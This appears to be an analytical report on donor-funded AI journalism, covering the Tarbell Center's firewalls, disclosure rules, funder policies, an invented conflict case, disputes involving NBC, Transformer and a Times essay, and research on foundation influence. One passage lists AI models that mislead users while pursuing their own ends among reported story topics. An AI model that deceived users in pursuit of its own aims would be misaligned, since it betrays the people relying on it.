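A firewall is a rule that bars donors from any part in editorial decisions. The Tarbell Center has two, according to its executive director, Cillian Crosson, as reported by Abu-Fadel. One separates donors from the center's work, and the other separates the center from the newsrooms it supports. If Coefficient Giving wanted to stop a fellow's story in The Guardian, it would have to get past Tarbell's managers and then The Guardian's editors. This is good protection against direct orders. But Tarbell settles on AI as the subject and chooses which candidates to put forward before a newsroom's editors take over, so neither firewall limits those choices.

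Some newsrooms used to have a stricter firewall that kept journalists from knowing who paid for their work. The Institute for Nonprofit News, a network of 500 nonprofit newsrooms, rejects in its *Membership Standards* the idea that journalists can be ethical only if they don't know who funds them. It points out that the public can't tell how well a firewall works, and it puts more trust in openness about funding. But a reporter who doesn't know a donor's name can't worry about offending that donor, and a published donor list removes this protection.

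The other half of a firewall is that only the newsroom's editors control coverage. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". The organisation behind Report for America makes the same promise to its hosts in Report Local's *Funding Guidelines*. Editors with full control can also correct for an intermediary's choice of reporter by turning down a one-sided idea or asking for another source. Their control does less to prevent self-censorship, because the editor who decides on a story may also want the funding renewed. Columbia Journalism Review quotes an editor at the election news site Votebeat who thinks newsrooms must be very specific about which employees may talk to funders. Keeping a funded reporter's editor out of fundraising would help.

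A ban on funders reviewing stories before publication stops them from asking for changes when changes would be easiest to make. Reporters may also write more freely if they know a funder won't see the story before the public does. They should still be able to check facts with a funder who appears in a story. The Pulitzer Center's *Ethics and Standards Policy* encourages reporters to check material with sources, but normally lets them share only the relevant parts.

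Published donor lists let outsiders look for signs of influence, though they don't prevent it. A list's usefulness depends on how large a gift must be before the donor is named. Members of the Institute for Nonprofit News generally name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year, while Tarbell names donors above $10,000. Poynter, the journalism training institute, uses a threshold of $50,000. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn was behind a gift to Tarbell of exactly $10,000. That gift would fall just outside Tarbell's disclosure rule, but Hobbhahn announced it himself.

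According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell reports the Future of Life Institute's support only as a range, from $100,000 to $1 million. Manifund puts it at $150,000. Based on the range, the support could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.8 percent of the $26 million in income that Manifund records for Tarbell.

Few readers will look up a donor list, so disclosure on the story itself reaches more of them. NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends a note at the bottom of every article saying that donors fund the newsroom and summarising or linking to the newsroom's independence policy. Readers can then judge whether the choice of reporter or subject has affected the article. However, a standard note is easy to skip, and it won't cover a particular donor's connection to a story. If a donor is suing someone mentioned in the article,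 for example, the newsroom needs to disclose that separately.

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest hands the story to someone else, so the reporter or editor most likely to self-censor no longer works on it. It works well when only one person has a tie to the subject, but less well when the donor supports the whole newsroom, because the replacement depends on the same money.

Varied funding also reduces self-censorship, since a newsroom with 20 equal donors can afford to lose one. The *Gift Acceptance Policy* of the American Journalism Project, which supports local newsrooms, calls for a "broad and diverse base of supporters". The NYU team warns that conflicts can be especially problematic with a single large donor. Tarbell is in that position, since it gets most of its money from Coefficient. Even if its four largest funders gave equal amounts, their opinions wouldn't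 vary much, because all four have close ties to the AI safety movement or effective altruism.

The American Press Institute, which advises newsrooms, reports that newsrooms strongly prefer general support, meaning money that isn't tied to a subject, because it best preserves independent journalism. The institute also warns them not to promise donors specific outcomes. A fellowship or grant for AI reporting isn't general support, because the donor has chosen the subject.

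### How the written policies compare

The table compares three payers with The Verge and Platformer, two newsrooms that appeared on Tarbell's list of hosts. It also includes Transformer, which Tarbell publishes.

| Organisation | Who controls stories | What readers learn about money and conflicts | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | Fellows and host newsrooms | Names donors above $10,000; asks newsrooms to disclose its support | Separate firewalls for donors and for the center |
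| Pulitzer Center | The center and its media partners, never donors | Names donors, except those who ask for anonymity | Reporters and donors may not make contact without telling senior managers |
| Omidyar Network | Reporters | Work paid for by its Tech Journalism Fund must credit the fund | Residents have regular access to its staff and partners |
| The Verge | Its own editors | Follows Vox Media's guidelines on disclosing conflicts | All editorial staff must follow its ethics policy |
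| Platformer | Its own editors | Publishes its founder's personal ties | Emails a link to that disclosure to every new subscriber |
| Transformer | Its own editors | Discloses the tie when it covers or interviews its funders | Funders may not choose or review stories |

All three funders give up control of individual stories, but they differ on contact between donors and reporters. The Pulitzer Center accepts that donors often have expertise and may pass on useful information, but it wants its managers to know before a donor and a reporter talk. Omidyar Network offers residents regular access to its staff, grantees and partners as a benefit. That access could help a freelancer find good sources, but she could also spend six months hearing mainly from people who share Omidyar's view of technology, and come to share it without anyone telling her to. The Pulitzer Center's rule is safer, and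 its reporters can still find experts for themselves.

Funders also differ on disclosure. Omidyar Network (2025) requires a credit on every published piece that its Tech Journalism Fund supports, whereas Tarbell only asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Tarbell could require disclosure without breaching its own firewall, because telling readers who funded a story does not affect its findings, though Tarbell may not want to dictate what a newsroom prints.

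The Pulitzer Center has the strictest written rule about accepting money. It turns down donations that raise even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and it regards disclosure as necessary but "not always sufficient". It's unclear how the center applies that rule to AI. Two of the foundations that support its AI work, Ford and Omidyar, bought shares in Anthropic in 2024. If they still own the shares, a fellow investigating Anthropic would be working with money from its shareholders. The center may have decided that such small stakes don't matter, which would be reasonable, but an explanation would help readers.

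Newsroom policies deal more with journalists' own ties than with donors. The Verge's *Ethics Statement* applies to all editorial staff, which presumably includes its Tarbell fellows. The Verge also follows the guidelines of its parent company, Vox Media. A sister publication, Vox (2026), summarises them as calling for disclosure of conflicts "when editorially appropriate", which leaves a lot to the editor's judgement. Vox's own rule on money is firmer. It discloses when it covers a company that currently funds or invests in it. That could be read as excluding past grants, and it doesn't obviously cover a donor who gives to an intermediary instead of to Vox.

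Casey Newton's fiancé is an engineer at Anthropic. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton says that they keep separate finances except for shared household expenses, and that his fiancé won't be a source or pass him confidential information. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars reporters from directly covering a company if they have a conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works at that AI company. Recusal is the stronger safeguard, but it's much harder for a newsletter that readers buy for one person's writing.

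Transformer's staff also may not own shares in companies they cover. However, the publication doesn't disclose friendships. This is less sensible in AI safety than in many other fields, because the field is small and a reporter, a researcher and a grantmaker may have known each other for years.

### Standards for newsrooms and for funders

The Institute for Nonprofit News has had common standards since 2009. Members must post an editorial independence policy, and the institute also looks for the same policy in their agreements with donors. An editor can then point to the policy if a donor asks for a favour. Members may not campaign for particular policies, apart from press freedom and public access to information. Anonymous gifts should generally make up no more than 15 percent of a newsroom's revenue. The institute recommends using them for general support, so that an anonymous donor can't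 pay for a particular kind of story.

The institute also considers whether a newsroom adds a note to stories about any organisation in which a director, executive or journalist has an interest. If the newsroom belongs to a charity with another purpose, its journalists shouldn't answer to the charity's board. Many foundations use these standards to decide which newsrooms can receive grants, but commercial outlets that host AI fellows, such as Bloomberg, don't need to follow them.

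The institute's communications director told Columbia Journalism Review that people worry too much about donors affecting coverage, and that newsrooms have dealt with the same fear about advertisers for years. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a carmaker that advertises in a newspaper doesn't usually pay the salary of the reporter who writes about cars.

The Institute for Nonprofit News offers a template for handling conflicts inside an organisation, the *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy*. Anyone who learns that a director, adviser or employee has a conflict involving a donor or the subject of a story must report it promptly. The board then hears the facts and votes. Directors with an interest must abstain and, if necessary, leave the room. The board keeps a written record and repeats the process every year if the conflict continues. An intermediary could use the same procedure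 for grants. For example, Newton is on the panel that assesses Tarbell's reporting grants, so he would have to report an application from someone at Platformer and stay out of the vote.

Until recently, there was less advice for funders. Poynter has released *Navigating Conflicts of Interest for Journalism Funders*, a free toolkit with guidance, a model policy to adapt and scenarios based on real situations. It covers conflicts that traditional policies may miss, because a foundation's donors, staff and board members often have deep ties to organisations covered by the newsrooms it funds. According to Geiger in *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*, these ties aren't wrong in themselves, but without clear rules they can damage editorial independence and public trust.

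The toolkit addresses conflicts of interest among funders, which a newsroom can't fix by itself. Suppose a foundation's board member owns shares in Anthropic, and a team the foundation supports publishes a damaging investigation of the company. The newsroom's firewall can keep him from changing the story, but he could still vote against the team's next grant. A good policy for funders would require him to declare the shares and leave that vote to others. Editors who knew about the rule would also have less reason to censor themselves.

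Funders adopt the Poynter policy voluntarily and can rewrite it, so a promise to use it means little until the funder publishes its own version. Poynter's *The Healthy Newsroom Checklist for Funders* and related guides give funders advice on talking to newsrooms without compromising editorial independence.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI company called Calder sues a campaign group called Model Watch for defamation. Calder alleges that the group exaggerated the failures in its safety tests. A fellow at a daily newspaper, the Herald, wants to cover the lawsuit. An intermediary called the Press Fund pays her salary and has the same rules as Tarbell. The fund has raised $10 million, including $8.9 million from the Alder Foundation, which supports stricter AI regulation. Model Watch gave the fund $8,000 in 2025.

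The Herald might never find out about that gift because it is below the Press Fund's $10,000 threshold, although a member of the Institute for Nonprofit News would normally have published it. The editor could ask the Press Fund whether Model Watch is a donor, but the question would reveal what the fellow is working on. Getting a full list of donors before any fellow starts work, in confidence if necessary, would be better.

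The fellow also has to interview Model Watch, since it is the defendant. Under a rule like the Pulitzer Center's, she would first have to discuss the interview with the Press Fund's managers. The rule is meant to stop donors from lobbying reporters, but following it here would reveal an unpublished story to the intermediary. She should tell her editor at the Herald instead, and a sensible rule would make an exception for donors who are in the news.

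The Herald could publish this disclosure:

> The Press Fund, a nonprofit, pays this reporter's salary. Model Watch, the defendant in this lawsuit, gave the Press Fund $8,000 in 2025. About 89 percent of the Press Fund's money comes from the Alder Foundation, which supports stricter regulation of AI. Herald editors approved and edited this article and did not show it to the Press Fund or its donors before publication.

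A note that mentioned only Model Watch would be accurate but misleading, because Model Watch accounts for 0.08 percent of the Press Fund's money and the note would omit the donor that provides most of it. The last sentence of the disclosure covers only what the Herald's editors did, because they can't be sure that nobody else shared a draft. If Calder advertises in the Herald or gives it free software, the note should include that too. The disclosure should appear when the story is first published, near the first mention of Model Watch. A note added after a complaint, as happened at NBC News, makes even an innocent connection look like something the newsroom tried to hide.

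The fellow doesn't need to recuse herself. The gift is tiny, it didn't pay for her post in particular, and she has no personal tie to Model Watch. Recusal would also take the story away from the Herald reporter best able to judge whether the group described the safety tests fairly. And if every small gift led to recusal, any organisation could keep fellows from investigating it by donating to the Press Fund.

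The answer would be different if she had worked for Model Watch, lived with one of its employees or was hoping for a job there. It would also be different if the defendant were the Alder Foundation, because her salary depends almost entirely on its money. In any of those cases, the Herald should give the story to a reporter on its own payroll, under an editor who doesn't negotiate with the Press Fund.

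Even if everyone keeps every rule and the fellow writes an accurate article that quotes both sides, the Press Fund's choices have still affected the newspaper. The Herald could assign someone to a long report on this lawsuit because an outside body pays for AI reporting, while a lawsuit against a local landlord may get four paragraphs. The Press Fund also chose this fellow from many applicants and trained her. If most of her lecturers were safety researchers, she may find Model Watch's account of the tests more believable than Calder's, and phone the experts she met on the course. A good editor can ask her to call others, but may not know the field well enough to notice which experts she has left out.

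The editor would also like the Press Fund to pay for a second year. That probably won't affect a story about an $8,000 donor. But if the fellow next proposed investigating the Alder Foundation's investments, the hope of more funding might lead the editor to suggest something else, and the Herald would then have no article in which to print a disclosure.

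## What have the disputes over donor-funded AI reporting been about?

Most of the public disputes over donor-funded AI reporting began when somebody looked up who had paid for a story they disliked. The first was over an NBC News article about OpenAI in October 2025, and five more had followed by the end of November 2026. OpenAI originally complained about one missing sentence, but later critics objected to a network of donors and to the company some of them had invested in.

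### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In the months before October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. A Tarbell fellow reported that number in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company, and suggested that the nonprofits were somehow connected to him. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation.

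The critics in NBC's article had different reasons for criticising OpenAI. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organisation objected as a philanthropy, because OpenAI had built up its enormous assets for the charitable purpose of benefiting humanity. Another critic, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to the Tarbell Center, which was paying the fellow's salary. The article didn't disclose this at first.

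The accusation against OpenAI was already public. On October 10, Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, California's AI safety law, while legislators were still debating it. Calvin also alleged that the company was using the Musk case as a pretext. Fortune isn't on Tarbell's list of hosts for 2025, so the subject evidently interested editors who had no Tarbell-funded reporter to assign to it.

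OpenAI suspected that competitors might be funding some of the groups, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, answered that her group wanted powerful technology developed openly and responsibly, and that any suggestion otherwise was false.

In December 2025, Tani reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. OpenAI's representatives pointed out the Future of Life Institute's support for Tarbell, and NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. Tani wrote that OpenAI was frustrated with who had paid for the reporting, not with the reporting itself. The Washington Examiner also mentioned the disclosure but not OpenAI's complaint, so its readers could have assumed that the disclosure had been there from the start.

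OpenAI had a good point. It had sent the subpoenas on the theory that its critics had undeclared backers, and NBC's article left out a payment from one of those critics, the institute, to Tarbell, which paid the reporter. Readers needed to know about the payment to judge either side. The institute has supplied less than 1 percent of the money that Manifund records for Tarbell, which is too little to give it much power over anyone's salary. According to Tani and the Examiner, the note that NBC added was about the institute. Open Philanthropy gave Tarbell much more, and the Examiner reports that it also funded the institute.

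Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI should have been examining itself instead of looking for a conspiracy. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said she had every reason to believe that Tarbell and its host newsrooms kept to standards that produce fair journalism. OpenAI declined to comment.

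Crosson's answer is persuasive about accuracy, because OpenAI knew whom it had subpoenaed and could easily have pointed out a mistake, but it doesn't address the missing disclosure. Tarbell's firewall keeps it out of fellows' stories, so it was up to the fellow and NBC's editors to check whether the article needed a disclosure. They could have compared the names in the article with Tarbell's published list of donors. Nobody has shown that Tarbell or the institute suggested the story, saw a draft or asked for changes.

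Tani treated the complaint as part of a longer fight over how the press covers AI. OpenAI had hired experienced political staff, including Democrats to lobby in California and Republicans to lobby in Washington. One observer told Tani that Sam Altman had also become more combative with journalists, comparing a reflective 2021 interview with Altman's 2025 appearance on *Hard Fork*.

Accelerationists and their allies had already objected to a similar programme in government. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created, was funding fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices. Critics of Tarbell make nearly the same complaint about newsrooms, arguing that they accept free labour and in return give one ideology an advantage.

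Tani advised editors to think twice about donor-funded reporters, partly because trust in the media was at a record low. He was mainly concerned about how the arrangement looks to readers. He wasn't accusing the fellows of poor work, and he thought OpenAI deserved strong scrutiny. He compared the arrangement to other ways media companies have loosened boundaries, such as taking a cut of sales of products they recommend. The comparison is a little unfair to Tarbell, since a commission depends on readers buying the product, while a fellow gets the same stipend whatever she finds.

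He also asked a leading expert on nonprofit media ethics about the fellowship, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### The Washington Examiner's articles

The conservative Washington Examiner published its review of Tarbell around the time Tani began asking questions. He cited the timing as a sign that opponents of effective altruism were singling Tarbell out, but he offered no evidence that OpenAI or anyone else had arranged the article.

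The Washington Examiner looked at stories by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent subjects. It also listed angles it associated with AI safety advocates and other critics of AI, including deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, data centres' energy use, chatbots that could enable self-harm or eating disorders, and AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends. It gave no counts, so readers can't tell what share of the stories dealt with these subjects.

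The list is also too broad to show the influence of one movement. Of its topics, only models that mislead are a distinctive concern of people who fear losing control of AI. Bigotry and energy use are closer to the interests of funders such as the Ford Foundation, and many parents would want to read about chatbots and self-harm no matter who paid the reporter.

The Examiner acknowledged that some fellows' stories were favourable to AI, but added that the same fellows often wrote negative ones. Its example was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported in October 2025 that a Chinese technology company's research had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later covered a study of how flattery by AI models could harm mental health. These stories look more like an ordinary month's reporting than a campaign. The Examiner played down the favourable stories by pointing out that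 negative headlines attract far more attention, but that is an equally good reason to expect negative headlines from reporters without donor funding.

The Examiner's article raised a wider suspicion about The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on policies related to abundance, progress and economic growth. The Argument later published an article arguing that people need to be able to sue AI companies, and a positive review of a book about AI's threat to humanity. The grant wasn't for coverage of AI, so the Examiner was in effect suggesting that an outlet will please its donor even on subjects the donor hasn't paid it to cover. That could happen and would be hard to detect, but editors who already agreed with Open Philanthropy would have published the same articles anyway.

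Crosson told the Examiner that Tarbell kept strict editorial independence from its donors and supported journalism "from a wide range of perspectives". The review didn't identify any false statements in fellows' work or any instance of a donor intervening.

The 2025 article was about effective altruism and never mentioned Anthropic. In September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Crozier (2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies backed organisations warning about the possible harms of AI. This charge is more serious than the first because it suggests that a company could benefit commercially from warnings presented as independent.

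Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's main donors all invested early in Anthropic, so the financial connection is real. But calling them "allies" suggests that they also share the company's goals, and some evidence points the other way. Dustin Moskovitz has called on Anthropic and its competitors to slow down, and Tani credited Tarbell fellows with scoops critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Putting "independent" in quotation marks also blurs the difference between funding and editorial control. Tarbell clearly depends on these donors for money, but its promise of independence is about who controls the stories.

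### Tarbell's grants to NPR and *Machine Gods*

Ten months after advising editors to think twice, Tani reported that NPR was taking Tarbell's money. Tarbell had awarded grants to NPR's Power and Influence team and to *Machine Gods*, the show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Tani described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement, which raised the question of whether that movement would influence the coverage. No particular story was in dispute because the grants were meant to fund future work.

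In response, Roose told Tani that Tarbell hadn't interfered in editorial decisions when Newton worked with it through his newsletter, Platformer, according to Abu-Fadel. Newton would certainly know if anyone had tried. But Platformer was on Tarbell's list of hosts for fellows, and a host that fell out with Tarbell would lose one subsidised reporter. The new grant goes to a company that Newton and Roose own, so they have more to lose by offending the donor.

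Newton has also sat on the panel that assesses Tarbell's reporting grants. If the panel had any part in the award to his show, Tarbell should explain whether he stayed out of the decision.

Crosson responded to the general question by describing Tarbell's two firewalls and its disclosure rules. He also expected the new fund to support a wider range of perspectives, which outsiders can eventually check against the list of recipients. Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell wants to fund investigations of how AI companies and allied political groups influence American politics. Donors to AI safety also try to influence politics, and an investigation by the NPR team of Coefficient Giving's spending in Washington would be better evidence of independence than any assurance from Tarbell.

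### Transformer and Nvidia's chief executive

On November 9, 2026, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called on Jensen Huang to resign as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Huang had just admitted to an affair. Press reports linked him to a former executive of a large Nvidia customer, whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. China denied the spying allegation.

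Hashim (2026), in *Jensen Huang should resign*, argued that Nvidia's board didn't need to settle the spying question first. Even if the woman was an ordinary civilian, he wrote, an affair with a customer was a conflict of interest, and Huang appeared to have misled employees, investors and the public by describing their dealings as normal. He added that Nvidia had repeatedly opposed chip export controls, and that the customer was suspected of smuggling chips into China.

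Huang stepped down three days later, Reuters reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom he helped* (2026). Nvidia's board reappointed him on November 23, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

Ifeng summarised an article by ZeroHedge, an American financial blog, which had tied Hashim's call to Transformer's funding. Transformer belongs to Tarbell, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Ifeng's headline therefore presented Transformer as an outlet linked to Anthropic's investors.

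Transformer's ethics page names Coefficient as its main funder, but Hashim's article doesn't mention the connection. Transformer's policy is to disclose the tie when it covers or interviews its funders, and Nvidia isn't one of them. A sentence about the funding would still have helped readers who followed a link to the article and had never heard of Tarbell.

It's hard to see how the article could have served Anthropic's investors financially. Reuters described Huang's departure as a blow to the AI boom, and Patience (2026), in *No Leather Jacket Required*, noted that data-centre companies Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money. Anthropic was due to price its shares six days after the resignation, so investors hoping for a successful listing would probably have preferred to avoid the disruption.

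Shared beliefs are a more plausible influence. Moskovitz wants AI companies to slow down, and Nvidia sells them the chips they need to go faster. Transformer had questioned the industry's arguments about China before the affair became public. In May it published an article by Yi-Ling Liu, a former Tarbell resident, on how Silicon Valley had persuaded Washington that the US was in an AI race. An editor with those interests might be quicker than others to judge Huang harshly.

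But others soon called for Jensen Huang to resign too. By November 11, they included members of Congress from both parties, the Fox Business host Larry Kudlow and the Economist (Wilkins, 2026). Neither Kudlow nor the Economist is known as an ally of the AI safety movement. If the funding affected Transformer's position at all, it may only have brought the article forward by two days.

NBC's editors could vouch for the independence of the fellow's reporting, but Transformer belongs to Tarbell, so no outside editors could do the same for the Transformer article. Readers have to rely on Transformer's own rule that funders may not choose or review stories. There is no public evidence that anyone broke that rule.

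Writers on the other side of the chip debate seem to have had sponsors too. A week after Hashim's article, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. The articles included defences of chip sales to China and attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't disclose a sponsor. One post labelled as an ad mentioned Build American AI, a political group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

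Model Republic presents most of the payments as likely but unproven, and its publisher, The Midas Project, is a critic of OpenAI. If the findings are right, the influencers hid much more from their followers than Transformer hid from its readers, since Transformer names its main donor on its website.

### Jasmine Sun's essay about Anthropic

The New York Times announced on November 17, 2026, that it had hired Jasmine Sun. The next day it published her essay about what Anthropic's employees believe, based on a year of conversations with them. Sun discussed their views on AI safety and whether Anthropic could keep to its mission once it had public shareholders. Anthropic set its share price the day the essay was published.

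Ifeng, again following ZeroHedge, reported that the essay didn't mention two organizations that had given Sun money earlier. She held one of Omidyar Network's $50,000 residencies in the first half of 2026, and she had also received a grant from Tarbell. Omidyar owns shares in Anthropic. Ifeng valued those shares at more than $55 million when trading opened, about 37 times what Omidyar had paid for them.

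Crosson replied that Tarbell hadn't funded the essay. Its grant had paid for an August article about data centres, and that article disclosed the support. Omidyar Network replied that its residents have complete editorial autonomy. ZeroHedge's article included no response from the Times, and neither the paper nor Sun appears to have answered the criticism publicly since.

Crosson's reply largely answers the complaint about Tarbell. The grant was for a different article on another subject, and readers of that article knew about it. Tarbell is also linked to Anthropic only indirectly, through a foundation whose main donors have moved their shares to a nonprofit. Ifeng repeated a Fox News figure of more than $4.7 million for Coefficient's support of Tarbell. Manifund's total is nearly five times as large, but the larger amount wouldn't make Tarbell a sponsor of the essay.

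Omidyar's reply is weaker. Its promise of autonomy concerns who controlled Sun's work, but the complaint was that readers didn't know about the money. The residency ran from January to July, and a year of conversations ending in November would have included all of it, so Omidyar's payments may have supported Sun during some of her reporting. An investor in the company had therefore paid a substantial part of Sun's income in the year of the essay. The Times should have told readers this, particularly on a day when some of them were deciding whether to buy the shares.

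The omission doesn't show that Sun went easy on Anthropic. Her residency had ended four months earlier, and she asked whether the company would abandon its mission, which isn't obviously a way to help sell its shares. Ifeng itself noted that there was no direct evidence of investors interfering with the essay. It's also unclear who was responsible for the omission. Sun's editors may have known about the residency and chosen not to mention it, or she may have failed to volunteer it, or they may have failed to ask.

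The stories of Sun and Transformer involve different donors, but ZeroHedge and Ifeng told them together, which made the funders look like a single group acting for Anthropic. Omidyar isn't among the main donors that Manifund lists for Tarbell, and it has focused more on competition and workers' power than on catastrophe. Owning shares in the same company doesn't show that the two funders coordinate their grants.

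### The Pulitzer Center's complaint about technology companies

Critics of the AI industry also object to donor money. When the Pulitzer Center introduced the AI fellows who began in September 2026, it complained that Big Tech was "capturing media through grantmaking" and spreading narratives of inevitability and extinction. The center didn't name a company or give an example.

OpenAI is an obvious target for criticism because it pays for AI projects in many American newsrooms. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024), the two companies funded a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute that began with five metropolitan newsrooms, including Chicago Public Media and the Minnesota Star Tribune. Lenfest's chief executive, Jim Friedlich, called the scale significant.

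OpenAI presents its gifts as a way to show that its technology can benefit society, not as a commercial necessity, according to Axios. The American Journalism Project similarly describes the AI studio it built with OpenAI's money as proof that newsrooms can use generative AI responsibly and to produce better journalism.

That similarity gives the Pulitzer Center's complaint some force. A nonprofit that supports dozens of local newsrooms has taken on the job of showing that its donor's technology is useful, and a newsroom that hopes for the next grant may not want to publish evidence that it isn't. But "capturing" implies that the grants have changed the news, and the center didn't point to any outlet that had dropped or softened a story about OpenAI.

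The center's point about extinction doesn't fit these gifts well, because they pay for tools such as translation software, and OpenAI says it wants to show the technology's benefits. Donors from the AI safety movement have paid for much more reporting on severe risks. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and several of the donors have owned shares in Anthropic, but their foundations aren't technology companies. The center may have been thinking of executives who warn about extinction in interviews, which requires no grant.

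The same announcement lists the center's own AI funders, including Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, which both bought Anthropic shares. A critic could therefore raise the same objection to a Pulitzer fellow's investigation of Anthropic as to Sun's essay.

### Missing disclosure, biased selection and false reporting

The complaints differ in what they allege and in how much their authors have shown. The Examiner's row covers only its 2025 review.

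| Dispute | Missing disclosure | Biased selection | False reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News on OpenAI | Yes; NBC added a note | Accelerationists alleged it | OpenAI named no error in public |
| Washington Examiner on Tarbell's fellows | Not the main complaint | Alleged, without counts | No error identified |
| Tarbell's grants to NPR and *Machine Gods* | No; the grants were public | The main worry | No story in dispute |
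| Transformer on Nvidia | Only on the article itself | Implied | No error identified |
| Sun on Anthropic | Yes, for Omidyar's money | Implied | No error identified |
| Pulitzer Center on Big Tech grants | Not alleged | Alleged, without examples | No story named |

Missing disclosure is the easiest complaint to prove and to fix. A newsroom could avoid most such disputes by requiring disclosure whenever a story mentions a recent funder of the reporter or of the intermediary that pays her, or a company that such a funder partly owns. NBC's original article and the Times essay would both have broken that rule. Hashim's article would have complied unless one of Transformer's funders owned Nvidia shares.

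None of these critics has publicly shown that a donor-funded article got its facts wrong. In the NBC case, that is some evidence that the article was accurate, because OpenAI had the records and a strong reason to use them. It is weaker evidence for Sun's essay, because only Anthropic's employees could say whether she had described their beliefs fairly. The note NBC added didn't contradict anything in its article, though critics sometimes treat a missing disclosure as proof that the reporting was slanted.

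A charge of biased selection is harder to answer with a correction or a note, because every article can be accurate even if the choice of articles is lopsided. The Examiner did not count the subjects that the fellows or other AI reporters covered, and Tarbell responded by describing its rules. Even a fair count would miss the stories that fellows proposed but their editors turned down.

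## Does donor funding change what gets reported?

No systematic study appears to have compared donor-funded AI stories with AI stories that newsrooms paid for themselves. Researchers know more about donor-funded journalism on other subjects, but they have mostly asked journalists and foundation staff about their work and have seldom compared published stories.

*Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) examines nonprofit outlets that report on international affairs. In 2017 the researchers interviewed representatives of ten foundations and nine intermediaries, along with 47 people at 13 news outlets. Three of the foundations, Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, now pay for reporting on AI, and the Pulitzer Center was among the intermediaries. The researchers chose international news because its nonprofit outlets depend so heavily on foundations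 that any influence should be easier to see. They expected weaker effects elsewhere, and this probably applies to large commercial hosts such as Bloomberg.

*The New Advertisers* (Ferrucci and Nelson, 2019) examines American nonprofit newsrooms that began online. Between 2015 and 2018, Ferrucci interviewed 37 journalists at 30 of these newsrooms, for an average of 71 minutes each, and seven employees of five foundations.

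The largest body of evidence is a 2023 survey by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 129 funders of journalism, 293 nonprofit newsrooms and 138 commercial newsrooms that had received donor support. The sample wasn't random. About 59 percent of the invited nonprofit newsrooms replied, compared with 30 percent of the commercial ones and 28 percent of the funders. Organisations that had handled donor money badly may have been the least willing to answer. The Lenfest Institute and the MacArthur Foundation, which both fund journalism, helped pay for the survey.

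### Direct interference

All three studies suggest that donors rarely give orders about stories. Scott and colleagues found that foundations generally didn't try to influence content directly. Some didn't advertise grants or approach newsrooms, because they worried editors would change their plans to fit the funding. The researchers also cite earlier work by Anya Schiffrin, who heard of donors phoning to suggest a story or criticise a published one. Studies that describe such cases tend to treat them as uncommon.

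In the NORC survey, 92 percent of nonprofit newsrooms and 83 percent of commercial ones said funders never saw stories before publication. Seventy percent of the nonprofits had never changed a story in response to a funder, and another 23 percent had never received such a request. The remaining 7 percent had either made a change or skipped the question.

The funders' own answers are a little less reassuring, because only about two-thirds said they never saw work in advance. Both results can be true, since a foundation with 20 grantees could not answer "never" if just one of them had shown it a draft. But the newsrooms' figures probably give too favorable a picture of how funders behave.

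Self-reports are weak evidence here, because admitting that a foundation gave an editor orders would damage both the newsroom and the foundation's investment in it. Scott and colleagues distinguish between having independence and being seen to protect it, and being seen to protect it benefits both newsrooms and funders. Still, hundreds of newsrooms answered the survey, and frequent interference would probably have shown up more often in their answers.

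### Choice of subject

The evidence that money affects the choice of subject is much stronger. The journalists Scott and colleagues interviewed tended to organise their coverage around the themes foundations paid for. They covered events from the angle of health or human trafficking, for example, and gave less attention to whatever fell outside the theme. Modern slavery, land rights, global health and development attracted the most support, while human rights, humanitarian aid and press freedom attracted less.

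The effort to protect newsrooms' independence encourages foundations to fund broad themes. A foundation that wants to reduce trafficking can't order a particular story without compromising the newsroom, and it may not want to support international news in general. If it funds coverage of trafficking as a theme, it can tell its board that it is working on the problem, and the editors can say they still choose the stories. The two sides look for "areas of alignment" before agreeing on a grant, sometimes for years. A Gates Foundation officer recalled one case in which the conversations lasted almost three years.

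A Tarbell placement rests on much the same compromise, with AI as the theme.

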